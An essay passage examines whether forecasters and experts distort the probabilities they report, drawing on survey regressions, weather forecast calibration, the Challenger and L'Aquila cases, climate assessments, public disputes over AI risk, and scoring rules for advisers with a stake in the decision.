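If λ is zero, the hydrologist reports honestly. If it is positive, she gains by being far from the average, and if it is negative, she gains by being close to it. Suppose she also sees a public gauge reading, and that the reading, her private signal and the prior are equally precise. If she is honest, she gives each a weight of one third. If λ is 0.7 and all her rivals behave as she does, the weight on her private signal rises to 62.5% and the other two weights fall to about 19% each.

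The average squared error of her own forecast rises from 0.33 to 0.46, but the error of a large group's average forecast falls from 0.22 to 0.07. This is because the private errors cancel and the average reflects more of the private evidence. The result matches the earlier finding that a simple average of forecasts can be more accurate when forecasters compete.

To test the model, Gemmi and Valchev used 15 series from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. The survey publishes its average forecast before the next round, so every participant can see it. They estimated

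outcome − forecast = α + β₁ × (her revision) + β₂ × (last published average − her last forecast) + noise.

If forecasts were honest and rational, β₁ and β₂ would be zero. A negative β₁ means the forecaster overreacts to her private information. A positive β₂ means she gives shared information too little weight relative to her own. The table gives estimates of both coefficients for forecasts of six series three quarters ahead, with standard errors in brackets. It also gives them for the Greenbook, the forecasts that Federal Reserve staff prepare before meetings on interest rates.

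| Series | Survey, β₁ | Survey, β₂ | Fed staff, β₁ | Fed staff, β₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real GDP | −0.34 (0.12) | 0.57 (0.08) | 0.24 (0.21) | 0.22 (0.18) |
| Consumer prices | −0.48 (0.11) | 0.68 (0.08) | −0.03 (0.19) | 1.11 (0.39) |
| GDP price index | −0.68 (0.05) | 0.81 (0.04) | 0.20 (0.21) | 0.39 (0.37) |
| Industrial production | −0.59 (0.15) | 0.79 (0.08) | −0.05 (0.09) | 0.01 (0.14) |
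| Unemployment | 0.11 (0.21) | 0.44 (0.11) | 0.12 (0.18) | −0.10 (0.09) |
| Federal government spending | −0.84 (0.03) | 0.91 (0.03) | −0.60 (0.23) | 0.46 (0.21) |

In the survey, β₂ is positive and significant for all 15 series, and β₁ is negative and significant for 12. For GDP growth, β₂ is 0.57, so if two forecasters raise their forecasts by the same amount but one started a point further below the published average, her new forecast will, on average, be too low by 0.57 points more than the other's.

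### Forecasts made without an audience

Gemmi and Valchev acknowledge that forecasters' overconfidence in their private evidence could produce the same signs. Their main answer is a comparison with the Fed's staff economists, who face the same forecasting problem but have no clients to attract, and whose forecasts the Fed publishes only after five years. Gemmi and Valchev find almost no bias in the staff forecasts, except in those of government spending.

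This is the best evidence that incentives matter, but it is weaker than it looks. The table also shows a large and significant β₂ for consumer prices, which their discussion does not address. The staff estimates are imprecise. For real GDP, the 95% range for β₂ runs up to about 0.57, the same as the survey's figure, though the staff and survey differ much more clearly for industrial production. The staff also work as a team, so colleagues can catch one person's overconfidence before it reaches the forecast. Kontogeorgos and Lambrias (2019), in *An analysis of the Eurosystem/ECB projections*, describe the results of similar tests on the staff projections of the euro area's central banks as generally encouraging. The European Central Bank publishes those projections, so teamwork or the lack of clients, rather than secrecy, may keep such forecasts undistorted.

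Gemmi and Valchev also find that forecasters underreact more to the last published average forecast than to the latest official figure for the quantity being forecast, though both are public. A forecaster who wants to differ from her rivals would do this, because she can use the published average to predict their forecasts. But a forecaster who thinks her rivals know less than she does might do the same.

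Random mistakes by honest forecasters could produce much the same estimates. If a forecaster accidentally publishes too high a number, her revision is too large and her forecast too high, which pushes β₁ below zero. If last quarter's mistake was downward, it leaves her below the published average, and correcting it produces a large upward revision but no error. The estimate of β₂ then has to be positive to offset the negative β₁. Gemmi and Valchev repeated their analysis with stricter rules for discarding extreme forecasts and found nearly the same coefficients, but such rules don't catch small mistakes.

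### The size of the distortion

Gemmi and Valchev estimate what forecasters really believe by fitting a more elaborate version of their model to 13 of the series. For each series, they choose λ and the amounts of noise in private and shared information so that the model reproduces the spread of the forecasts, the weight forecasters put on new information, and β₁. They can then calculate the forecasts that the same people would have given with λ set to zero, which they propose as a correction for anyone who uses surveys to measure beliefs.

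The estimates of λ average about 0.7 and range from 0.25 to 0.90. For real GDP, new information has a weight of 0.56 in forecasters' published numbers and 0.49 in their estimated beliefs. The spread among their beliefs is 44% of the published spread for real GDP and 27% for consumer prices. These percentages seem to compare variances, which would mean that the typical gap between two forecasters' beliefs about GDP growth is about a third smaller than the gap between their published forecasts. If all forecasters had reported their estimated beliefs, the squared error of the average forecast would have been 1.5 times as large for GDP and nearly three times as large for the GDP price index.

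The model matches the three quantities it was fitted to but underpredicts β₂, the coefficient meant to detect strategic reporting. It predicts 0.13 for real GDP, compared with 0.57 in the data, and 0.21 for nominal GDP, compared with 0.75. Gemmi and Valchev see this as a sign that their estimates are conservative. It could also mean that something else, such as overconfidence or careless errors, produces much of the pattern.

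If forecasters are overconfident, their published numbers are their credences, and correcting for shading would attribute to them beliefs they never held. The correction might still make individual forecasts more accurate, because it reduces the weight on private evidence that forecasters have overweighted.

### The case for overconfidence

Broer and Kohlhas think that overconfidence explains the data better than contest incentives do. A forecaster trying to win a contest moves her forecast away from what the public information implies and towards her private evidence. Since that evidence is equally likely to lie on either side of the public information, her errors should on average be unrelated to the public information. Broer and Kohlhas found instead that inflation forecasters overreacted to some public information (the survey's last published average) and underreacted to other public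 information (changes in unemployment and the exchange rate).

They propose that forecasters overrate their own information and think it is better than other people's. Such a forecaster expects the published average to respond little to events, because she thinks her colleagues know little. When it rises by a point, she infers that something large has happened and overreacts. But she also thinks the average is unreliable, so she is inclined to ignore it. The balance between these effects varies across public signals, so she overreacts to some and underreacts to others.

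Survey participants seem to be overconfident. Many of them give probabilities for different inflation rates as well as a single forecast. Inflation fell inside forecasters' 95% ranges only 72% to 85% of the time, depending on how Broer and Kohlhas calculated the ranges. Their evidence that people think their own information is better than others' comes from managers of firms in New Zealand, so it may not apply to professional forecasters.

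Gemmi and Valchev reply that Broer and Kohlhas should have measured how much the published average surprised each forecaster, not just how high it was. With that change, the forecasters underreact to the average in every series. But their basic model doesn't predict this result either, and to reproduce it they have to assume that forecasters also disagree about what is normal in the long run.

Adam, Kuang and Xie (2025), in *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts*, measure shared information more directly. Their survey prints the latest official figures beside the boxes where forecasters enter their answers, so the figures are hard to miss. They found that forecasters overreacted to information that neither these figures nor their own earlier forecasts explained, stuck too closely to those earlier forecasts, and in most cases underreacted to the new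 figures. They estimate that forecasters think the error in their private information is between a half and a fifth of its real size. If the hydrologist thought the error in her signal was half its real size, she would forecast 1.6 metres instead of 1. Adam and colleagues leave the cause open, since a wish to stand out would have the same effect as overconfidence.

People with no audience to impress also overweight their own judgement, which supports overconfidence as an explanation. *Belief Distortions and Macroeconomic Fluctuations*, by Bianchi, Ludvigson and Ma, used machine learning to work out what respondents could have learned from public data. They found that every type of respondent they studied, including ordinary households, relied too much on personal judgement.

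Comparing anonymous surveys with signed ones does little to separate the two explanations. Individual forecasters overreact about as much in the anonymous Survey of Professional Forecasters as in the signed Blue Chip survey, but they may be submitting the same numbers to both. When the European Central Bank asked members of its anonymous panel how they answered, more than 90% in 2008 and more than 80% in 2013 said they submitted their latest available forecast instead of preparing a new one.

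Comparing two statements by the same person is more promising, because overconfidence should affect both. In *Reporting biases and survey results*, Manzanares and García did this with the European Central Bank's panel, whose members give both a single figure and probabilities for different outcomes. On average, the single figures were more optimistic than the same people's probabilities implied, predicting higher growth and lower inflation. This looks more like shading than a mistake about the evidence, although some forecasters may produce their single figure by a different method.

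An experiment could directly test whether forecasters want to stand out. Hack, Pavlova and Rostam-Afschar (2025), in *Determinants of Professional Forecasting*, describe one in which randomly chosen members of a German panel learn what share of their colleagues had previously forecast lower growth than they did. A forecaster who wants to stand out would have a reason to move her forecast away from the middle when she learns that it is there.

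### Forecasters who want a particular outcome

Forecasters who have a stake in how people respond tend to bias their forecasts in the direction that benefits them. Harrison Hong and Jeffrey Kubik (2003) found that, among equally accurate stock analysts, the more optimistic were more likely to move to a prestigious firm. When analysts covered companies whose shares their own employer had helped to sell, their career moves depended more on optimism and less on accuracy. This shows that employers reward optimism, though some of the analysts they reward may sincerely believe their forecasts.

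Governments gain from predicting healthy budgets, since an optimistic forecast lets them spend more without announcing a deficit. Jeffrey Frankel (2011) examined official forecasts from 33 countries and found them too optimistic on average. The budget balance fell short of the forecast by about 0.2% of GDP one year ahead and 1.5% three years ahead. Chile, where panels of independent experts supply the main assumptions, avoided the problem. This suggests that the bias depends on who makes the forecast, though one country is limited evidence.

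Some members of the committee that sets US interest rates take part in its meetings but cannot vote, which puts them in much the same position as the regulator's adviser, who can affect the decision only through the number she reports. Peter Tillmann (2011) found that non-voting members who favoured higher rates predicted more inflation than their colleagues, and that those who favoured lower rates predicted less. He concluded that they used their forecasts to influence the committee's decision. But a member who sincerely expects high inflation will also favour higher rates, so some of this pattern would appear even if everyone were honest.

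### The wet bias

Weather forecasts are much simpler to check, because forecasters state probabilities thousands of times. If it rains on 20% of the days when a forecaster says "20%", her forecasts are *calibrated*. Eric Bickel and Seong Dae Kim (2008) checked 14 months of rain forecasts from the Weather Channel, an American broadcaster, at 42 places. Short-range forecasts between 40% and 90% were calibrated, but overall the channel predicted too much rain, especially in summer. In *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), Nate Silver reports that when the channel said there was a 20% chance of rain, it rained about 5% of the time. The government's National Weather Service was well calibrated.

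Silver's explanation for this "wet bias" is that viewers blame the forecaster when rain spoils a picnic but don't mind an unexpectedly sunny day. Broadcasters want to please their viewers, while the government's forecasters depend much less on viewers. Overconfidence is a poor explanation, because a forecaster who trusted her evidence too much would push a 5% chance towards zero, not up to 20%.

Viewers who believe the exaggerated number can lose money. If a precaution costs a tenth of the loss it prevents, a viewer who hears "20%" when the real chance is 5% will take it and pay twice what it is worth. A viewer who has seen the records can read "20%" as "5%" and avoid overpaying.

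### What carries over to rare disasters

Economic forecasters revise too far toward their private evidence, and they generally don't herd. How much of this is misreporting is unresolved. Gemmi and Valchev's account implies that honest reporting would remove more than half of the variance among published growth forecasts, while Broer and Kohlhas's implies that it would remove none. The evidence that stakes distort forecasts is more varied, but it points more consistently to distortions that serve the forecaster.

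Most of these tests compare forecasts with outcomes, which is rarely possible for disasters. If an expert gave a 5% chance to each of many independent disasters whose true chance was 2%, an investigator would need about 250 to 300 such forecasts to have an 80% chance of detecting the exaggeration. A disaster that can happen only once provides at most one outcome to compare with a forecast.

The incentives also differ. Economic forecasters compete for clients, but an expert on catastrophes may care a great deal about the decision itself, like the committee member who has no vote. The wet bias suggests that she will overstate small risks if she expects people to blame her for failing to warn them.

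Averaging may also help less with expert panels than with economic forecasts, where individuals exaggerate in different directions and their exaggerations largely cancel. If most experts on a panel want the same precaution, they will lean the same way, and their average will be as biased as they are.

Manzanares and García's comparison does not depend on outcomes, so it would work for forecasts of disasters. An investigator could ask experts for the same probability in two forms, or once in public and once in confidence, and see whether the answers differ. Matching answers would not prove that the experts were honest, because people readily reuse a number they have already published, as happened in the European panel.

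## Have experts on catastrophic risk been shown to distort their estimates?

There is very little direct evidence of experts stating probabilities of catastrophe that they did not believe. Officials have given figures that were badly wrong, and some clearly wanted to reassure the public, but to show that an expert distorted an estimate, an investigator needs to know what she believed as well as what she stated. Nobody asked the experts in the cases below for the same estimate in two forms, as the European Central Bank asks its forecasters. Evidence of their beliefs comes from colleagues' estimates, interviews and recorded phone calls.

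### The Space Shuttle

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the Rogers Commission, which investigated the breakup of the Space Shuttle *Challenger* shortly after launch in January 1986, which killed its crew of seven. His appendix to the commission's report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 per flight to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates, and NASA managers gave the very low ones. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

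Experience with similar rockets suggested a much higher risk. The range safety official had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature designs, and that special care might bring the rate slightly below 1 in 100. Each shuttle used two such rockets. NASA officials replied that because the Shuttle carried people, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman wondered whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or ought to be.

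He also collected estimates of the chance that the Shuttle's main engines would cause a mission to fail.

| Source of the estimate | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall center | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

The manufacturer's engineers, whose employer had a commercial interest in the engines, gave a figure closer to management's than to the Marshall engineers'.

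The Shuttle flew 135 missions and lost two vehicles. If the risk had been 1 in 100,000 per flight, the chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million, so management's figure was almost certainly wrong, but the managers may have believed it. Feynman thought they might have wanted to assure the government of NASA's success to keep its funding, or might have been sincere, which would mean that they hardly communicated with their own engineers. The Christian Science Monitor's *Panelist Feynman raps NASA* reports him saying more bluntly that NASA had either intentionally misled Congress and the public or lacked common sense.

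Some of Feynman's evidence suggests that the managers had deceived themselves. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the rocket joints on earlier flights. In one case the erosion reached a third of the depth at which a seal had failed in a test, and officials called this "a safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the seals were not designed to erode at all. Officials used such arguments with one another when deciding whether to fly, which suggests they were not only trying to mislead outsiders. They may still have found the arguments easier to accept because a delay would have been costly.

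### L'Aquila

On 6 April 2009 a magnitude 6.3 earthquake struck the Italian city of L'Aquila and killed 309 people. A long series of smaller tremors had alarmed residents, and on 31 March the government's Major Risks Commission had met there to assess the danger. Prosecutors argued that official reassurance led people to abandon the local custom of leaving the house after a strong shock.

Investigators had a recording of a phone call from the day before the meeting, in which Guido Bertolaso, the head of Italy's Civil Protection Department, told a regional official that he had asked his deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, to hold the meeting. According to the Italian news site Blitz Quotidiano, Bertolaso wanted to silence "any imbecile" immediately and calm people's worries. In the transcript quoted by Space Daily, he called the meeting a "media event" and said officials were not worried and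 only wanted to reassure people.

The recording shows that Bertolaso had chosen the message before the experts met. It also suggests that he wasn't worried, so the reassurance may have matched what he believed. Residents who knew about the call would still have had reason to ignore the reassurance, because they could expect to hear it whatever the experts thought.

Part of the reassurance was the idea that small tremors release energy and so make a large earthquake less likely. Rosen reports in the geophysics magazine *Eos* that the recording implicated Bertolaso in planting this idea. According to *Appeals court overturns manslaughter convictions of six*, the prosecutor Romolo Como told the court that one commission member, Franco Barberi, had asked the other experts what they thought of it and none had replied. They may have rejected the idea but not wanted to contradict officials, or they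 may have been silent for other reasons.

According to Nature (2011), the prosecution accused the scientists of failing to evaluate and communicate the risk, and of giving the public "incomplete, imprecise, and contradictory information". Commentators have often misdescribed the charge as failing to predict an earthquake. Physics World reports that Italy's geophysics institute called the allegations unfounded because there was no accepted method of short-term prediction. This only partly answers the charge, since an adviser who cannot predict an earthquake can still say how uncertain she is.

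In October 2012 the court convicted all seven defendants of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. An appeal court acquitted the six scientists in November 2014 and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. Cartlidge (2015), in *Why Italian earthquake scientists were exonerated*, quotes the appeal judges as calling the reasoning behind the convictions "uncertain and fallacious". The supreme court upheld both decisions a year later (*Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case*, Physics Today, 2015). Prosecutors also tried Bertolaso over the phone call, and a court acquitted him in 2016. Lucy Jones of the US Geological Survey told Physics World that the appeal verdict seemed appropriate, since De Bernardinis had made the public statements that played down the risk. But the courts ruled on negligence and the causes of the deaths, so their verdicts don't establish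 what anyone believed.

*La Repubblica* published a recording of a call on 9 April, days after the earthquake, between Bertolaso and Enzo Boschi, then head of the geophysics institute. The newspaper alleged that Bertolaso had wanted the experts to issue a press release that concealed the truth, Blitz Quotidiano reports. Boschi said in an interview, also reported by Blitz Quotidiano, that his institute's data had pointed to the danger of more strong shocks, that the commission never discussed the institute's report, that Bertolaso "did not want to cause alarm", and that nobody ever issued the press release. If he was right, officials withheld a warning that their own experts had prepared, which is closer to misreporting than anything known about the earlier meeting. But Boschi was one of the seven defendants, so he had a reason to emphasise other people's part in events.

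### Climate assessments

In both of these cases the people accused of understating a risk stood to gain from doing so, but climate scientists have been accused of understating a risk that many of them want governments to take more seriously. Hansen (2007) argued in *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* that reticence was keeping scientists from communicating the threat of a large rise in sea level. Hansen, a climate modeller at NASA, had felt the pressure to be cautious himself. In *Climate Catastrophe* (2007) he recalls that after he published a paper in 1981 on the likely effects of fossil fuels, the US Department of Energy reversed a decision to fund his group and criticised parts of the paper. According to BioEd Online, some of his colleagues disliked what they saw as his impatience with science's normal caution.

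Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, call the same tendency "erring on the side of least drama". They compared projections by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, with later measurements. The IPCC's 2001 report projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. Arctic summer ice shrank faster than the models had simulated. The projections also left out the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost would release. Temperatures mostly stayed within the projected ranges.

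The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. replied in *Science is the Shortcut* (2013) that Brysse and colleagues' evidence was thin. He counted eleven comparisons in their paper, in which five projections were accurate, five were underestimates and one was an overestimate. If errors were equally likely in both directions, at least five of the six errors would be underestimates about 11% of the time, so the tally is only suggestive. Pielke also noted that the IPCC's 2007 report contained 2,744 findings, and that a former chair of the panel had said the mistakes people found in it all seemed to overstate the impact of climate change. However, Brysse and colleagues focus mainly on the IPCC's work on physical science, whereas some of Pielke's examples, such as disaster costs, concern the consequences for people.

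More recent checks have had mixed results. Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on* reports that in 1996 the IPCC projected a rise of almost 8 centimetres over the next 30 years, and the actual rise was 9. The IPCC underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by more than 2 centimetres, so it must have overestimated something else. Camargo, in *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations*, finds that the two agree well over 96% of the ocean's area. The regional projections were too high in some places and too low in others, and tended to overestimate the rise from added water.

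Even a consistent bias towards mild projections would not show misreporting. Brysse and colleagues think it comes mostly from scientists' respect for restraint and scepticism, which leads them to demand stronger evidence for alarming conclusions. They see the same reluctance in geologists who resisted the theory that a meteorite killed off the dinosaurs, although no industry or government had a stake in the question. If they are right, the scientists' credences in alarming conclusions are too low, but they report them honestly.

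Their interviews contain some evidence that published figures differed from private ones. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, told them in 2009 that for many of the IPCC's scenarios the scientists' best guesses "were actually worse than those in the report". He explained that people stop believing someone who cries wolf too often. This is the clearest statement in any of these cases that experts published something milder than they believed, but he was describing other people's beliefs and gave no figures. Neil Harris, a contributor to two IPCC reports, also said the reports had underemphasised the more extreme possibilities. He attributed this partly to fossil-fuel industry attacks on Ben Santer, a lead author of the 1995 report.

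An earlier episode shows why scientists might have feared raising a false alarm. In February 1992 NASA warned that an ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected and no hole appeared. The *Washington Times* accused NASA of spreading panic, and a spokesman said the agency would issue no further press release until it had "a complete story to tell". The reputational models described earlier predict this kind of response to a false alarm.

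The IPCC's 2007 projection that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100 is harder to classify. It left out any future acceleration in the flow of the polar ice sheets, because the available models could not simulate it reliably. The report stated this, and several of its authors told Brysse and colleagues that it was the best judgement possible at the time. Critics thought the projection gave the impression of a smaller rise than was likely. An adviser who says what her number leaves out isn't hiding her credence, but people who see only the number may be misled.

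*Estimating global mean sea-level rise and its uncertainties by 2100 and 2300* (Horton, Khan and colleagues, 2020) comes closest to comparing an official estimate with what experts believe. The researchers asked 106 experts how likely the sea was to rise by more than 98 centimetres by 2100 if emissions stayed high. The IPCC's previous assessment implied a probability of 17%. The experts said 45% on average, and a survey five years earlier had produced 42%. But the experts surveyed were not necessarily those who wrote the assessment, and their comments suggest that recent research on collapsing ice cliffs had raised their highest estimates. A report that many people have to agree on can also be milder than most specialists would be individually, even if nobody misreports.

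### Opposite charges about artificial intelligence

In the debate about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI), people on each side have accused the other of not believing what they say. In October 2025 Jack Clark, co-founder and head of policy at the AI developer Anthropic, published an essay saying that many people were "pretending that AI cannot threaten humanity", according to eWeek's *White House and Anthropic Clash Over AI Regulation*. David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, responded on the social network X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Pietsch (2025), *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Regulatory capture means getting rules written for one's own benefit. Sacks also said that the company's campaign for state regulation was damaging start-ups.

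Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also rejected the charge and stressed his agreement with Vice President JD Vance. The technology investor Reid Hoffman defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

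Sacks's charge, as reported, rests on motive alone. Anthropic might gain from rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow, but it might also gain if its warnings were sincere and people heeded them. Clark's word "pretending" has the same weakness. He didn't attribute a motive to anyone in particular, and people who dismiss the danger may think it is small. Developers also have conflicting motives, because talk of danger can make their products seem powerful but can also frighten customers and invite restrictions.

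Insiders have also accused AI companies of saying too little. In June 2024 a group of current and former employees, mostly from OpenAI, published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that the companies had substantial private information about the risks of their systems, weak obligations to share it, and strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was essential. The letter gave no example of a company stating a lower probability than its staff believed, so it is better evidence that companies had the opportunity to understate risks than that they did so.

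Differences between two expert groups' estimates do not show that either group is insincere. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, for example, AI specialists put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while forecasters with strong records on other questions put it at 0.38%. This gap could arise without dishonesty if the specialists know more about AI, or if people who already fear AI are more likely to become specialists.

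### Telling misreporting from sincere belief

Evidence helps to settle whether someone is misreporting only if it is more likely under misreporting than under honest reporting, or vice versa. Several kinds of evidence could meet this test, and each can rule out some motives for misreporting but not others.

One test is to compare experts' public and confidential answers. An expert who says 10% in public and 2% in confidence is probably adjusting the public number to protect her reputation or her employer's. But anonymity does not remove an expert's stake in the decision. An adviser who says "5%" to influence a regulator would have the same reason to say it in an anonymous survey if she knew that the regulator would read the results.

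For AI, the closest evidence is a 2023 survey in which Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading conferences. Grace's team reported the answers without names, and the median respondent put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5%. Serious concern is therefore not limited to people who speak for companies, but the survey can't show whether any particular executive is sincere.

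Private documents are useful because people have less reason to perform for colleagues than for the public. In 2017 Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote to Elon Musk, with whom they had helped to found OpenAI, that they shared his fear of a dictatorship by whoever controlled advanced AI. The email, which came out in Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI, suggests that some of the company's public concern was sincere at the time. But Musk was also its main funder, so they had a reason to agree with him. Internal papers can also repeat a misleading figure, as when NASA, in its safety analysis for a planned plutonium-powered mission, called success "necessarily" almost certain.

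Experts can also show that they mean what they say by giving something up. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected this to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. He put the chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at about 70%. OpenAI later said it would not take the shares of people who refused to sign. His refusal makes it very unlikely that he gave his warnings for money.

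Resigning from a well-paid job shows that an expert cares a great deal about the decision, but it is weaker evidence that the probability he gave was his credence. Suppose an adviser's credence is 2%, but by her own values she is £10 million better off if she tells the regulator "5%" and he believes her. She might well resign from a good job to say it. An adviser who cares that much has a stronger reason both to warn and to exaggerate. Keeping a job at an AI company doesn't prove that someone thinks the risk is small either, since she may believe that the technology will be safer if people like her build it.

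Comparing what one person tells different audiences avoids some of these problems. Sam Altman wrote on his blog in 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. At a hearing in May 2023, a senator read this to him and suggested that he might have been thinking of jobs. Altman answered mainly about jobs, but when pressed, he said his worst fear was that the industry would cause significant harm to the world. Two weeks later he signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. His emphasis seems to have varied with the audience, but he never gave a probability that could be compared across these occasions. An internal risk assessment that gave one probability, and testimony by its author in the same month that gave another, would be much stronger evidence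 than Sacks or Clark offered.

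## Can payment for accuracy keep an adviser with a stake honest?

It is hard to tell whether an expert believes the probability she reports, so a decision-maker may do better to pay her in a way that rewards honesty. A strictly proper scoring rule does this for an adviser with no stake, but the regulator's adviser has one, so her payment must be large enough to outweigh it. Suppose everyone will learn within a few years whether the disaster has happened, so the regulator can score her report.

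### The price of a small lie

Suppose an adviser's credence is 2%, and the regulator will order a measure if she says 5%. By her values the measure does £10 million more good than harm, but she would pay only £1,000 of her own money for it. If the regulator takes her number at face value and pays her by the Brier score, with a maximum payment of S, saying 5% instead of 2% lowers her expected payment by 0.0009S. She will be honest only if S is more than about £1.1 million, or 1,111 times her stake.

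The logarithmic score does better. Under it, the lie costs her S times

0.02 log(0.02/0.05) + 0.98 log(0.98/0.95) ≈ 0.012,

so S must be about £82,000, or 82 times her stake. The table gives the same multiples for other credences, in each case for an adviser who must multiply her number by two and a half to get her way.

| Credence | Report that triggers action | Brier: S as a multiple of the stake | Logarithmic: S as a multiple of the stake |
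|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 11 | 5 |
| 2% | 5% | 1,111 | 82 |
| 0.2% | 0.5% | 111,000 | 850 |
| 0.02% | 0.05% | 11 million | 8,600 |

The expected Brier penalty is proportional to the square of the gap between report and credence, so when the probabilities are ten times smaller, the payment has to be a hundred times larger to deter the same proportional exaggeration. Under the logarithmic rule, the expected penalty for overstating a small probability by a given factor is roughly proportional to that probability, so the payment has to be only about ten times larger. Under both rules, scoring is weakest for rare disasters, where an adviser can report several times the risk they believe in and lose almost nothing.

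Instead of handing over all of S, the regulator can pay a modest fee and subtract the penalty. But if the adviser honestly says 2% and the disaster happens, she will owe £1.07 million under the Brier score or £322,000 under the logarithmic one. Few advisers could pay that, and the penalty does less to deter an adviser who knows she can't pay it.

No payment is large enough to keep the adviser honest at every credence. With S at £1.1 million she is honest if her credence is below 2%, but at 4.9% saying 5% costs her about £1. Lies this close to the 5% threshold do the regulator the least harm. If he orders the measure when the probability is 4.9%, he loses £200,000 on average by his own values, compared with £6 million when it is 2%.

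### Deducting a known stake

In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2012), Boutilier proposes that the decision-maker pay the expert a proper score minus whatever his decision is worth to her. If the regulator orders the measure, he deducts £1,000, which cancels the adviser's gain from it. Only the score is left, so she does best to be honest even if S is small. Boutilier proves that every payment scheme that keeps such an expert honest has this form. Any score that ignores the stake gives her an incentive to misreport at some credence.

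The stake can also depend on the outcome. By the adviser's values, the measure saves £990 million if the disaster comes and wastes £10 million if it doesn't. Suppose she would personally pay a ten-thousandth of these sums to secure the saving or avoid the waste. The measure is then worth £99,000 to her if the disaster comes and loses her £1,000 if it doesn't, an expected gain of £1,000 when her credence is 2%. To offset this stake, the regulator would adjust her payment only if he ordered the measure, deducting £99,000 if the disaster came and adding £1,000 if it didn't.

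She may refuse to take part, however, especially if she thinks he would order the measure without her advice. Boutilier works out the cheapest scheme that an expert would always accept. When she reports between 1% and 5%, the regulator skips the measure and gives her a bet that pays £99,000 if the disaster happens and costs her £1,000 if it doesn't. The bet is worth the same to her as the measure, so she gains nothing by lying, but she also gains nothing by giving the exact number. A regulator might find it hard to explain why he paid his adviser £99,000 after a disaster he had chosen not to prevent. Boutilier concedes that compensation isn't worthwhile when the expert's stake is as large as the decision-maker's. He recommends using experts whose interests are small or close to the decision-maker's, or who can be required to give a forecast.

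The regulator will seldom know the stake exactly. Suppose he knows only that the measure is worth between £900 and £1,100 to her, and he deducts £1,000. She can then gain at most £100 by lying, so a Brier payment of £111,000 will keep her honest at 2%, a tenth of what he needed before. Boutilier shows more generally that if the decision-maker knows every part of the stake to within δ, the expert can gain at most 2δ by misreporting, or δ if the decision-maker estimates every part in the same way. He also bounds how far she will move her number and how much the decision-maker can lose. Since she can change the decision only by crossing a threshold, the penalty for misreporting has to be steep only near the thresholds.

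Keeping the threshold secret also helps, though Boutilier points out that it doesn't remove the temptation to misreport. Suppose the adviser thinks the regulator's threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10%, and the regulator pays her by the £1.1 million Brier score without any deduction. Each percentage point she adds to her report then raises the chance of action by 10 percentage points, and her best report is about 2.45%.

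### A stake the regulator doesn't know

In a working paper, *Contracting for Decision-Relevant Beliefs*, Cowgill (2026) shows that a regulator who is uncertain about an adviser's stake and asks only for a probability can't both ensure exact honesty and use the forecast to decide whether to act. Suppose there are two possible stakes, and an adviser with either one might hold any credence. Then under any scheme that makes honesty optimal for all such advisers, the chance that the regulator acts must be the same whatever probability the adviser reports. The regulator can still reward accuracy under such a scheme.

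The proof is short. Let the scheme order the measure with probability A(r) after a report r, and pay the adviser m₁(r) if the disaster happens and m₀(r) if it doesn't. An adviser with credence q and stake θ who reports r expects

θA(r) + m₀(r) + q[m₁(r) − m₀(r)].

For a given report r, her expected payoff is a straight line in q with slope m₁(r) − m₀(r), which depends only on the payments. Her best payoff at each credence is the highest of these lines, so it forms a convex curve. If honesty is optimal, the line for the report q touches the curve at q, so the curve's slope there is m₁(q) − m₀(q), whatever her stake. (A convex curve can have kinks, but too few to affect the argument.) The curves for the two stakes therefore have the same slope everywhere, and the gap between them is constant. When both advisers are honest, this gap is the difference between their stakes multiplied by A(q),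 so A(q) is constant too.

An adviser whose credence is almost exactly 5%, the regulator's threshold, can get the measure adopted by slightly raising the probability she reports. To keep her honest, that increase must cost her exactly what the measure is worth to her. If it costs £1,000, an adviser just below the threshold with a stake of £1,100 will overstate, and one just above it with a stake of £900 will understate.

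Cowgill stresses that the theorem holds however close the two stakes are. But Boutilier's bounds imply that if the stakes are close, the adviser will lie only slightly, and only near the threshold. The theorem matters most when the regulator has little idea whether the adviser is a zealot, a neutral expert or someone paid by the company.

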